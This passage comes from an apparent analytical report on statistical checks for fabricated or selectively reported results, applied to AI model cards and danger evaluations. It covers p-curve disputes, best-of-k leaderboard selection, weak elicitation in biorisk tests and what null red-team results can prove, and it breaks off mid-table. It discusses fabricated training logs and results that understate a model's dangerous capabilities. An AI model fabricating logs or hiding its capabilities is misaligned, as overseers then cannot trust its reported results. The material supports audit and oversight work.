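Looking beyond the first digit may also help where Benford's law does apply. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) describes traders whose declared transaction values passed a first-digit test but looked highly suspicious under newer tests. An inspector could use these results to decide whose records to open first, without having to suspect fraud on this evidence alone.

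Developers rarely publish long lists of token counts or timings, so the best opportunity for digit analysis may be a private audit. An auditor who received the log for every item could have thousands of numbers to test. The successful laboratory cases suggest comparing these numbers with logs from the auditor's own runs of the same model rather than with a theoretical distribution. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* also recommends comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic.

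Someone fabricating results at an AI company would probably not type thousands of numbers by hand, and a simple script can produce uniform last digits. Numbers from a language model might also pass a first-digit test, because *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that digits in a large collection of training text closely follow Benford's law and that models' numerical errors are biased towards small digits.

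According to *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), AI-fabricated scientific tables repeat values more often than human ones, have columns that rise or fall more steadily, and use fewer decimal places on average. But an honest table in a model card could easily share these features, because newer models usually score higher and developers tend to round to one decimal place.

Copied logs would be even harder to detect. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks and replaced part of some training records with genuine statistics from earlier in the same run, plus a little noise. They tested three general-purpose anomaly detectors, but no digit tests. Given a random fabricated record and a random honest one, the detectors rated the fabricated record as more anomalous at most 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A digit test would probably struggle too, because the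 copied numbers keep most of the statistical properties of genuine ones.

Re-running part of the training was much more effective. When Nguyen and colleagues re-ran ten randomly chosen segments of each training run, they caught about half to two-thirds of the runs that were 10% fabricated, at least 96% of those that were 30% fabricated, and all of those that were 50% fabricated.

An auditor could adapt this idea to evaluation logs. If 10% of the logged results were invented, a random sample of 29 items would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Recognising an invented result would take more work, because the auditor might have to run each sampled item many times, and a single invented success on an item that the model usually solves would still look normal.

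## Too many favourable results: p-curve and excess-significance tests

Even when every number in a paper is possible and the results vary as much as they should, too many of the results may have turned out the way the authors hoped. Researchers in psychology and medicine test for this in two ways. They examine how small the significant p-values are, or they compare the number of significant results with the number the studies should have produced.

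### How p-curve works

*P-Curve* (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2014) proposed a test based on the p-curve, which is the distribution of the p-values below 0.05 in a set of studies. The test excludes higher p-values because researchers leave many non-significant results unpublished.

If there is no real effect, every p-value is equally likely, so each 0.01-wide band below 0.05 should contain a fifth of the significant results and the p-curve is flat. A real effect makes small p-values more common. In studies with 46% power, about six p-values fall below 0.01 for each one between 0.04 and 0.05. With 79% power, the ratio is about 18 to one. P-hacking has the opposite effect, because a researcher who keeps trying new analyses will probably stop soon after p drops below 0.05, so intense p-hacking can pile up results just under that cut-off.

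To test for an excess of small values, the analyst divides each p-value by 0.05. If there were no effect, the result would be the chance of a significant p-value being at least that small. The analyst adds up the natural logarithms of these chances, multiplies the total by −2 and compares it with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per study. For p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04, the chances are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.8, the statistic is 14.71 and the combined p is about 0.02, so selective reporting alone is unlikely to explain the three results. The calculation assumes that the p-values are independent, concern the hypothesis of interest and would be uniform if there were no effect.

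In *The Search for Significance*, Krawczyk (2015) collected over 135,000 p-values from five experimental psychology journals and found an apparent excess of just-significant ones. He thought self-serving bias was a more likely cause than deliberate fraud, since a researcher can easily become convinced that the analysis with p = 0.048 was the right one all along. The articles reported only about 16.5% of the p-values exactly and gave the rest as inequalities such as "p < .05", so building a p-curve usually requires recalculating the values from test statistics.

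A p-curve with many small values doesn't always indicate a real effect. Erdfelder and Heck (2019), in *Detecting Evidential Value and p-Hacking With the p-Curve Tool*, review conditions under which null effects produce such a curve, and question whether a pile-up of p-values near 0.05 proves p-hacking. The pattern also depends on how researchers select results, because running many tests and reporting only the smallest p-value will not produce a pile-up just under 0.05. AI developers have more reason to choose the best score than to stop at the first significant one, so p-curve would probably miss their most natural form of selection.

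### The dispute over p-curve

In 2015 the inventors of p-curve stopped using logarithms to combine p-values and switched to Stouffer's method, which converts each chance into a z-score and adds up the z-scores. *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (Morey and Davis-Stober, 2025) shows that with this method a single result near the cut-off can cancel all the others. In its example, three studies have z-scores of 4, 3.4 and 1.964, and the combined p is 0.048. Rounding 1.964 to 1.96 raises the combined p to 0.198.

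They also object that stronger evidence can weaken the result. The analyst ignores a study with p = 0.051 but must include one with p = 0.049, which then counts against the whole set. A significant p-curve strictly implies only that at least one study had a real effect, but users often treat it as validating an entire literature. Morey and Davis-Stober reviewed 270 p-curve analyses, 84% of which found "evidential value". They recommend against using the tests in their current form.

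In *P-curve works in practice*, Simonsohn (2025) accepts that p-curve can behave in these ways but argues that it does not often do so. In his simulations of about ten studies, lowering every p-value by 0.001 weakened the combined result in at most 2.8% of cases. Adding an eleventh study with p = 0.04988 reduced p-curve's power by at most 5%, and a study with 35% power has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of producing a p-value that close to the cut-off. The p-curve software also shows how the result changes when the user drops the most extreme values.

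He defends Stouffer's method because it favours several moderately strong results over one extreme result, which might be an error or a fraud. Five p-values of 0.01 give a combined p of 0.03 with Stouffer's method and 0.097 with logarithms. One p-value of 0.000001 and four of 0.045 give a combined p of 0.68 with Stouffer's method and 0.012 with logarithms.

Simonsohn's defence seems reasonable for a set of ten or more independent studies. It is weaker for a single document with three or four p-values, where one borderline result could decide the outcome and dropping it would leave very little evidence.

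P-curve can also estimate the average power of a set of studies, and critics have a stronger case against this use. Morey and Davis-Stober give an example in which true average power is 66% but the estimate approaches 87%, and adding more studies does not correct the error. *Conducting Meta-Analyses Based on p Values* also finds that p-curve overestimates effect sizes when studies differ moderately or greatly in their true effects. Replication Index's *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026), which promotes a rival method, reports that p-curve predicted a 91% success rate for a large set of psychology replications, but the actual rate was 36%. Simonsohn blames the bias on studies with extremely high power, not on variation in general. Even if he is right, the bias could also affect AI evaluations, because many comparisons between AI models have extremely high power.

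### Counting significant results

Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007), in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*, proposed the second kind of test. The sum of the studies' powers is the expected number of significant results, E. If O of the n studies were significant, the statistic is

A = (O − E)²/E + (O − E)²/(n − E)

and the analyst compares it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Suppose ten studies each have 60% power and nine are significant. E is 6, A is 3.75 and p is 0.053. With so few studies an exact calculation is better, and it gives a 4.6% chance of nine or more successes. Ioannidis and Trikalinos used a lenient cut-off of 0.10 because the test often misses real excesses, so they would count this as one.

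A study's power depends on the true effect size, which nobody knows. Analysts usually estimate it from the published studies, and Simonsohn and colleagues note that publication bias affects such estimates. An inflated estimate raises E, the expected number of significant results, and hides part of the excess.

The psychologist Gregory Francis applied this reasoning to single articles. If an article reports five experiments, each with 60% power, the probability that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. Francis treated a probability below 10% as a sign that the results were too good to be true. Simonsohn objected in *It Does Not Follow* (2012) that Francis was himself reporting selectively, by publishing critiques only of the articles that failed his test. He also argued that failing the test reveals little, because hardly anyone publishes every study they run, and that readers need to know whether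 the effect remains after correcting for selective reporting.

Francis later tested all 44 eligible articles with at least four experiments that *Psychological Science* published from 2009 to 2012, and 36 fell below his cut-off. This largely answers the first objection but makes the second more pressing, because a test that flags four-fifths of the eligible articles in a leading journal doesn't help readers decide which of them to distrust.

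### Why p-curve has little to work on in model cards

Model cards contain few p-values. An analyst could calculate them from scores and item counts, but 0.05 has no special importance in a benchmark table. A developer gains from a higher score whether or not the lead is significant, so even very selective reporting gives no reason to expect p-values to cluster just below 0.05.

Large samples can also make p-curve uninformative. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026) tried p-curve on 291 estimates of how much pupils fell behind during the pandemic. The median sample was 50,000 pupils and the largest was almost 11 million. Sixty-one p-values were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and about 175 more were below 0.001. Nearly the whole curve was therefore bunched next to zero, and Luskova and colleagues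 called it "structurally uninformative". A caliper test, which compares the numbers of results just above and just below the cut-off, was little more useful because it had only three estimates to compare at the standard width.

Some of their other methods did find signs of selective reporting. Their two preferred corrections reduced the average learning loss from 0.14 to about 0.12 standard deviations, so the main finding held. A reader who looked only at the p-curve might have taken the many tiny p-values as proof that there was no selective reporting.

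Many benchmark comparisons would produce the same kind of curve. For example, Mythos 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 at finding known software flaws is about seven standard errors if the two scores are independent, which puts p below one in a trillion. That rules out luck, but p would be the same whether the developer had made only this comparison or had made a hundred and reported the best.

Like the Test of Insufficient Variance, p-curve is better suited to a series of small human trials. But it uses only significant results, so it can't assess the non-significant ones that developers usually hope for in safety tests.

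### Counting benchmark wins

The excess-significance test has a closer equivalent in model cards, because an analyst can count how often the new model beats its rival. If the new model had a 70% chance of leading on each of ten independent benchmarks, it would lead on all ten only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so a report showing it ahead on all ten would look suspicious. This adaptation is only a proposal, and it has three weak premises.

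The 70% chance of winning a benchmark depends on the better model's true lead. On a benchmark of 500 items where both models score around 70%, a true lead of 1.5 percentage points gives the better model about a 70% chance of finishing ahead. A true lead of five points raises that chance to 96%, and the chance of winning all ten benchmarks to about 65%. Gains between model generations are often five points or more. The analyst can't say how surprising the sweep is without knowing the true lead, which is what the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

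Benchmark results are also correlated. A model that is better at one programming test will probably be better at another, and general improvements in reasoning can help with mathematics and science too. If a common factor gives any two of the leads a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a favourable result on every benchmark rises from 2.8% to about 25%, even though the chance on each one is still 70%.

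The most serious problem is that the developer chose which benchmarks to report. If a new model is exactly as good as its rival, and so has a 50% chance of winning on any benchmark, a developer that runs 20 independent benchmarks has a 59% chance of getting at least ten wins to report. A table of only wins may therefore show only that the developer left out its losses. This problem is much like Simonsohn's second objection to Francis.

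*Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) simulates p-hacking and finds that a researcher who measures ten unrelated outcomes and reports a significant one gets a false positive roughly 40% of the time. Closely related outcomes give fewer false positives because they offer fewer separate chances. Correlation between benchmarks therefore makes it harder for a developer to assemble a clean sweep by choosing among them, though it also makes an honest clean sweep more likely.

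A win count would be more useful if someone other than the developer had chosen the benchmarks, or if the developer had committed to a list before testing. Without such a list, a reported loss, such as Fable 5.2's to Gemini 4 Carbon, is mildly reassuring, but the developer may have left out other losses.

### The best of several noisy scores

Developers can select among versions of a model as well as among benchmarks. Suppose a developer tests k equally good versions and publishes the highest score. The expected result is

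true score + c × standard error

where c is the average maximum of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. The table shows the inflation for models whose true score is 70%, if the errors in their scores are independent.

| Versions tested | c | Inflation with 500 items (points) | Inflation with 10,000 items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
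| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 | 0.9 |

If every version answers the same items, the errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. With a correlation of 0.75, the figures in the table halve.

Real versions usually differ in quality, and then choosing the highest scorer also tends to pick a better model. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of τ and each measured score has a standard error of σ, the share of the winner's advantage over the average version that comes from luck is, on average,

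σ²/(σ² + τ²)

When the two are equal, half of the apparent gain will disappear in a fresh test.

Selective publication can't be detected from a single published score, but it may leave a pattern across many. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, studied surveys of models that diagnose brain disorders. Reported accuracy tended to fall as samples grew, although a properly trained model should do at least as well with more data. Chance errors are larger in small samples, so publishing only impressive results can exaggerate accuracy more in small studies. Overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its data, has a similar effect.

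Saidi and colleagues modelled both causes and estimated the accuracy that models would approach with unlimited data. They estimated 73% for schizophrenia (interval 70% to 81%), and a later study of brain scans from 1,100 people reported 80%. They estimated 87% for autism (interval 80% to 93%), but a later study of 1,026 people reached only 75%. Their correction may therefore not have removed all of the exaggeration.

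An analyst could look for the same pattern in a model card by comparing the size of each claimed lead with the number of items in the benchmark. Larger leads on smaller benchmarks would be consistent with selection, but they could also be real, because some small benchmarks are new and very hard, and models may differ more on them.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

The best-known allegation of best-of-k selection in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers could test several private versions there before choosing which one to release. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. The Llama 4 version that Meta entered publicly in the arena was also not the one people could download.

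Singh and colleagues also found that the leaderboard's data went mostly to a few companies. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They also estimated that training on even limited extra arena data could improve a model's relative performance on arena-style questions by up to 112%. This advantage is separate from that of best-of-k selection, which can raise a score by chance alone, because the training makes the model better suited to the leaderboard's questions and voters.

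LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said that it publishes scores only for the models that developers release, so developers cannot simply report their highest score from private testing. It also invited all developers to submit more versions. It criticised the paper's simulation of best-of-k selection for treating differences in ability as luck.

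LMArena's criticism of the simulation is fair, since some of the winner's lead will normally be real. But its publication rule removes the inflation only if the public score excludes the votes used to choose which version to release. Suppose 27 equally good versions each have a score with a standard error of eight points. The winner's score will be about 16 points too high on average. If the leaderboard then collects three times as many new votes and pools them with the old ones, the inflation drops to about four points, whereas counting only the new votes removes it.

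Developers can also test different prompts and settings on a single model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) tested 11 configurations on 20 models, using two tasks with known answers. In one, the models judged which of two days of eating contained fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. A configuration counted as a successful "hack" if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. Of the successful configurations, 72.7% failed on the next model released. On the other task, detecting AI-written peer reviews in a set from 2020, 73.9% failed.

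Chance alone could explain much of the calorie result. The task used 100 pairs of days, and 100 coin tosses give at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. If the configuration made no difference, around 69% of successful hacks would therefore fail the second time. Many of the successful configurations may just have been lucky, which is the same problem as publishing the best of k versions.

Thomas and colleagues recommend that researchers register the prompts, settings and analysis in advance, then run them on the first eligible model released afterwards. An AI developer could adapt this by fixing the set-up for each benchmark before it finishes training a model. With less effort, it could instead publish the number of versions and settings it tried, which would let readers estimate the inflation.

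## Bias toward null results in safety reporting

The null results that developers usually hope for in danger tests, which p-curve ignores, need checks of their own.

Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, distinguish two ways of producing too many null results. In reverse p-hacking, researchers adjust the data or the analysis until a significant result becomes non-significant, for example by dropping a few subjects. In selective reporting of null results, they don't change the analysis but publish a test only if its result is non-significant.

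### Missing differences in behavioural ecology

Chuard and colleagues looked for both practices in experiments that assigned animals to groups at random. Researchers often check that the groups don't differ in something like body size, because a difference could undermine their conclusions. With random assignment, any difference is due to chance, so 5% of these checks should be significant at the 0.05 level.

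Chuard and colleagues expected 12.5 of 250 articles to report at least one significant difference, but only four did. Chance would produce four or fewer about once in 200 times (p = 0.005). The expected figure is conservative, since the articles contained 510 tests, about 25 of which should have been significant.

Fewer p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.10 than between 0.10 and 0.15. If researchers had nudged their p-values just past the 0.05 cut-off, the lower band should have contained an excess. Chuard and colleagues therefore consider selective reporting the simplest explanation. They can't exclude reverse p-hacking, because a change to the data may push a p-value well beyond 0.10. Some authors also wrote only "NS" or "P > 0.05", which may have reduced the count in the lower band.

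This method requires knowing how often to expect a significant result. For safety tests, that rate depends on how dangerous the model is, which is what the developer is trying to find out. Ten null results in a row could mean that the model is harmless, that the tests were weak, or that the developer left out alarming results.

At the 0.05 level, 5% of tests should give significant results even if the model is harmless, and more should if it is dangerous. A developer that ran 59 independent tests would therefore have less than a 5% chance of seeing no significant results. An analyst could use this to check model cards, but that would be a new use and would rarely work. Few cards contain 59 p-values, and tests on the same participants aren't independent. Exact tests on small counts and tests that correct for multiple comparisons also give false alarms less than 5% of the time.

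### OpenAI's biothreat study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment on whether GPT-4 helped people find information relevant to biological weapons. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4, which made four arms of 25 people. The biologists used a research version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five tasks, and expert graders scored the answers on ten-point scales without knowing which arm each came from.

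| Average gain with GPT-4 (points out of 10) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI summarised this as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. It had applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual cut-off by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants make 50 possible comparisons. OpenAI did not state how many it counted, but if it counted all 50, each p-value had to fall below 0.001 instead of 0.05.

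Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces the risk of false alarms. If GPT-4 had made no difference, 50 independent tests at the 0.05 level would have had a 92% chance of producing at least one. But the correction makes real effects much harder to detect. If GPT-4 raised scores by half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect, a one-sided test with 25 people per arm would have about a 54% chance of detecting it at the 0.05 level and about an 8% chance at 0.001.

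In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and therefore made no correction. If the footnote refers to the experts, it implies that their gain of 0.88 points was at least 0.47 standard deviations and that its 95% confidence interval could have extended as high as 1.9 points. In that case, "at most a mild uplift" would describe the estimate, but the study would not have ruled out a larger effect.

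The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. In his view, it is meant for researchers who try many unrelated tests without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI was testing one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. He called the result the opposite of p-hacking, though probably inadvertent. He added that a study this small could not rule out an effect.

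Some of Marcus's supporting arguments are weaker. The experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and he compares this to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did every task, so a group that happened to contain better biologists would tend to lead on all five. He also notes that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the score that OpenAI considered concerning, compared with one of the 25 without it. Chance alone would favour the GPT-4 group at least this strongly 17% of the time.

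His main objection is persuasive, but the best solution would have been to name total accuracy as the main outcome before the study began. OpenAI mentions no such plan, and without one, choosing total accuracy after seeing the results would have looked like ordinary p-hacking.

The study doesn't look like deliberate reverse p-hacking either. OpenAI published the footnote and the data, acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects, and concluded that GPT-4 may help experts find dangerous information. It also wrote that false negatives are "potentially much more costly" than false positives when testing for risk, which is an argument for a less strict correction.

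### Null results without a p-value

Many tests for dangerous capabilities do not involve significance testing. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A developer can compare the model's scores with a threshold or with the scores of human experts. A low score may reflect how the developer ran the test as well as what the model can do.

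One influence is elicitation, the effort made to bring out a model's full ability. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 post by Zach Stein-Perlman, collects cases in which a different set-up gave a much higher score:

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Difference in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench (AI research tasks), Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | A different tester and set-up |
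| Google DeepMind's test of AI research ability | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | DeepMind later counted several attempts |
| One set of Meta's computer-security tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers elicited the model better |

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Sonnet 3.6 a score 0.30 higher than Anthropic's. Anthropic's own score rose by only 0.03 from that model to the next, Sonnet 3.7, so the score depended more on who ran the test than on which model was tested. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable to METR's, but Stein-Perlman thinks it should have explained why.

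The number of attempts matters because an attacker can often try again. A model with a 10% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed after one success in ten tries, because it thought developers could probably improve such a model easily. By the time of Stein-Perlman's post, Anthropic was giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks.

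Strict grading can have a similar effect. In OpenAI's biothreat study, participants who missed a preliminary step got no accuracy points for later steps in that section. Walsh (2024) explains in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone who made one early mistake could score about as low as someone who got everything wrong. OpenAI graded this way because a real attempt would fail at the missed step. This makes sense for measuring complete success, but it can hide the help a model gives with the other steps.

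A developer can also set a threshold so high that almost any result falls below it, or fail to explain what the threshold means. Stein-Perlman's main complaint is the lack of explanation. OpenAI's o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI described the fourth as nearly saturated. It still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, without saying which results would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had saturated a set of biology questions, so the test could no longer rule out danger. For the Claude 4 models, it reported scores below the threshold without repeating the warning.

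Stein-Perlman calls his elicitation examples cherry-picked, so we can't use them to estimate how much developers typically underestimate their models. He also notes that Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous computer-security capabilities, though Meta's tests had not been good enough to show this.

Others have also separated the conclusion from the evidence for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it accepted the conclusion after considering later evidence, including its own tests. Epoch AI found no strong evidence in the biology evaluations that models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but mainly because the evaluations reveal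 so little. It therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions.

Those precautions changed the purpose of the tests, because a developer that has already adopted safeguards no longer needs to show that its model lacks the capabilities they address. Anthropic (2025) describes activating its AI Safety Level 3 protections with Claude Opus 4, including measures to stop the model from helping with certain weapons-related tasks. In its first Risk Report under the current version of its safety policy, Anthropic assesses capabilities and safeguards together.

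This reduces the incentive to find low capabilities, but it doesn't remove the preference for null results. The developer may still want to show that the model falls short of the next threshold, such as CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, or that testers could not get any harmful answers past the safeguards.

### Comparing effort within one card

An outsider could look for weak elicitation by comparing how a developer tested the same model for capability and for danger. This check is only a proposal. If the capability table reports the best of several attempts with a full set of tools, and the danger table reports one attempt without tools, the danger scores are probably too low.

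| Setting | Possible warning sign in the danger table | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Fewer than in the capability table | Human experts have to grade every answer |
| Tools | No search or code execution | The developer wants to keep the test secure or prevent the model from looking up answers |
| Time or tokens | A lower limit | The tasks are shorter |
| Model version | An earlier version, or one that refuses | The test is meant to measure the safeguards |

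Some evaluations have restricted the model's tools. In the 2024 biothreat study, OpenAI gave participants GPT-4 without web browsing or data analysis, citing security, and acknowledged that these tools could have made the model considerably more useful. AI Lab Watch also notes that OpenAI's Deep Research, a system built to search the web, scored 70% on professional-level hacking challenges without internet access. Solutions to such challenges may be online, so that restriction could also have had a good reason.

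Neither case proves that a developer put more effort into its capability tests. To show that, an analyst would need both set-ups from the same card and no good reason for the difference. The examples in Stein-Perlman's post mostly compare different testers or different dates.

The comparison could also favour the developer. OpenAI gave its experts a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse, which made the danger test more demanding than a test of the public model would have been. An analyst should therefore list all the differences before deciding whether they favour the developer.

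### What zero harmful answers can prove

Suppose a developer asks a model 100 dangerous questions and gets no harmful answers. The true rate of harmful answers could still be about 3%. If the rate is p and the answers are independent, the probability of seeing none in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

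This approximation, called the rule of three, also applies to GPT-5.5's rate of zero in AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks, where GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 6.3%. If each model had 48 runs, as the published rates suggest, GPT-5.5's true rate could be as high as 6%. The zero would then be weak evidence that GPT-5.5 behaved better than Sol.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same mathematics to work out which claims a clean result can support. Kaur works at the research arm of a security company, and the paper is a preprint. The paper's table of sample sizes includes two useful standards. Under the first, a model with the stated harm rate should have less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers. Under the second, a model with half that harm rate should be ten times as likely to give none as a model with the stated rate.

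| Harm rate | Prompts for the 5% standard | Prompts for the tenfold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is therefore large enough to provide good evidence about harms that occur in 1% of answers, but it provides almost no evidence about much rarer ones. A clean result on AdvBench is only 1.3 times as likely from a model with a harm rate of 0.05% as from one with a rate of 0.1%. For harms rarer than about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean answers would be less than twice as likely from a model with half the harm rate. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for such rare harms.

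These figures assume independent prompts, but many benchmarks contain clusters of similar requests. If the prompts come in groups of ten and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. The upper limit on the harm rate when no harmful answers are found rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%.

To interpret a null result, readers also need to know whether the test would have caught a dangerous model. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same test on a model known to have the capability. Suppose a team can get harmful answers from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail with a safe model as with a dangerous one. If it instead succeeds with 85% of safe models, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail with a safe one. Interpreting a null result therefore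 requires the success rate on safe models as well as on dangerous ones.

Developers often leave out even the basic counts. In nine public reports by developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. Anthropic's card for Claude 2 reports four problem cases out of 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that the rate per response is unknown. If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever at least one of its responses was harmful, between four and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

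### Testing whether an effect is small enough

An equivalence test can show whether a null result is good evidence that an effect is small. The researchers decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter in each direction, then use two one-sided tests to check whether they can rule out effects beyond those limits. With the usual 5% cut-off, the trial passes if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits. For a danger test, normally only the upper limit matters.

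Suppose OpenAI had decided that a one-point gain in accuracy would be worrying. Its experts gained 0.88 points on average, so the study could have ruled out a one-point gain only if its standard error had been below about 0.07 points. That is far more precision than can be expected from 25 people per arm.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend equivalence tests whenever a safety study produces a non-significant result. They think such studies should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern. For a medium effect and a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, this would take about 88 people per arm. They want researchers to preregister their plans and to report p-values with and without corrections for multiple comparisons. Sensitive details could go to a government AI institute instead of a public registry.

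Their review of earlier studies suggests that developers are far from this standard. Four of the nine entries in their table give no sample size, and four give no result beyond "not significant". In one of Anthropic's trials, people who used Claude Sonnet 4 to draft weapons-acquisition plans scored 1.7 times as high as people without it. The difference was not significant, but without a sample size or a confidence interval, a reader can't tell whether the trial was good evidence of a small effect. For Claude Opus 4, the ratio was 2.5, a significant difference.

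### A null result with its interval

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a null result in a form that readers can assess. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The participants attempted tasks in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks.

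Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The percentages match the counts, and a one-sided Fisher's exact test on the counts gives the published p-value of 0.759. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6.

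Hong and colleagues explain that the interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder than they had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the success rate they observed without the models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

They also reported results that pointed towards an effect. More people with language models completed the cell-culture task, 68.8% against 55.3% (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025). The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. An analysis added after the trial, and labelled as such, estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely,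 with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit happens to match the one for the main outcome. The published counts confirm the first 2.62, but checking the second would require the data.)

Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold for one task after the trial ended but before learning which participants had used language models, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to produce a null result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of their funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

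They conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. Whether the main result supports this depends on what counts as substantial. The interval excludes a fivefold improvement, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect large enough to cause concern, but it includes a doubling.

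## Comparing what was planned with what was reported

Hong and colleagues' trial is easier to trust because they registered their main outcome before it began, so anyone can compare the plan with the paper. Outcome switching means reporting different measures from those specified in advance without saying so. If investigators measure 12 outcomes and report only the three that improved, every number they publish may still be correct, so their paper can pass GRIM and every other arithmetical check.

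### The COMPare project

In late 2015 a team at Oxford compared the planned and reported outcomes of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). The team looked for a protocol dated before each trial began. Only 29 trials had a public one, so for the rest they used the registry entry as it stood before the start date, which they could recover because registries keep old versions. One researcher searched each paper and its appendices for every planned outcome and for any unplanned ones. A second researcher checked this work and a senior one repeated it. Each trial took one to seven hours.

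If a paper declared a change to an outcome, Goldacre and colleagues counted that outcome as correctly reported, whatever the reason for the change. They took this rule from the CONSORT reporting guidelines, whose publishers listed all five journals as endorsers.

The investigators had planned 97 primary (main) outcomes and 818 secondary ones. The papers omitted 19 of the primary outcomes and 367 of the secondary ones, and included 365 new outcomes that were not declared as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one discrepancy.

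Other accounts give smaller counts, presumably because the team was still revising its data. Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response* (2016) lists 301 missing outcomes and 357 additions, and *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* lists 354 and 357. The final figures of 386 missing outcomes, 365 additions and five outcomes that authors reported under the wrong heading add up to 756, the total that Goldacre and colleagues give.

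They wrote to the journal about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared additions per trial | Letters published |
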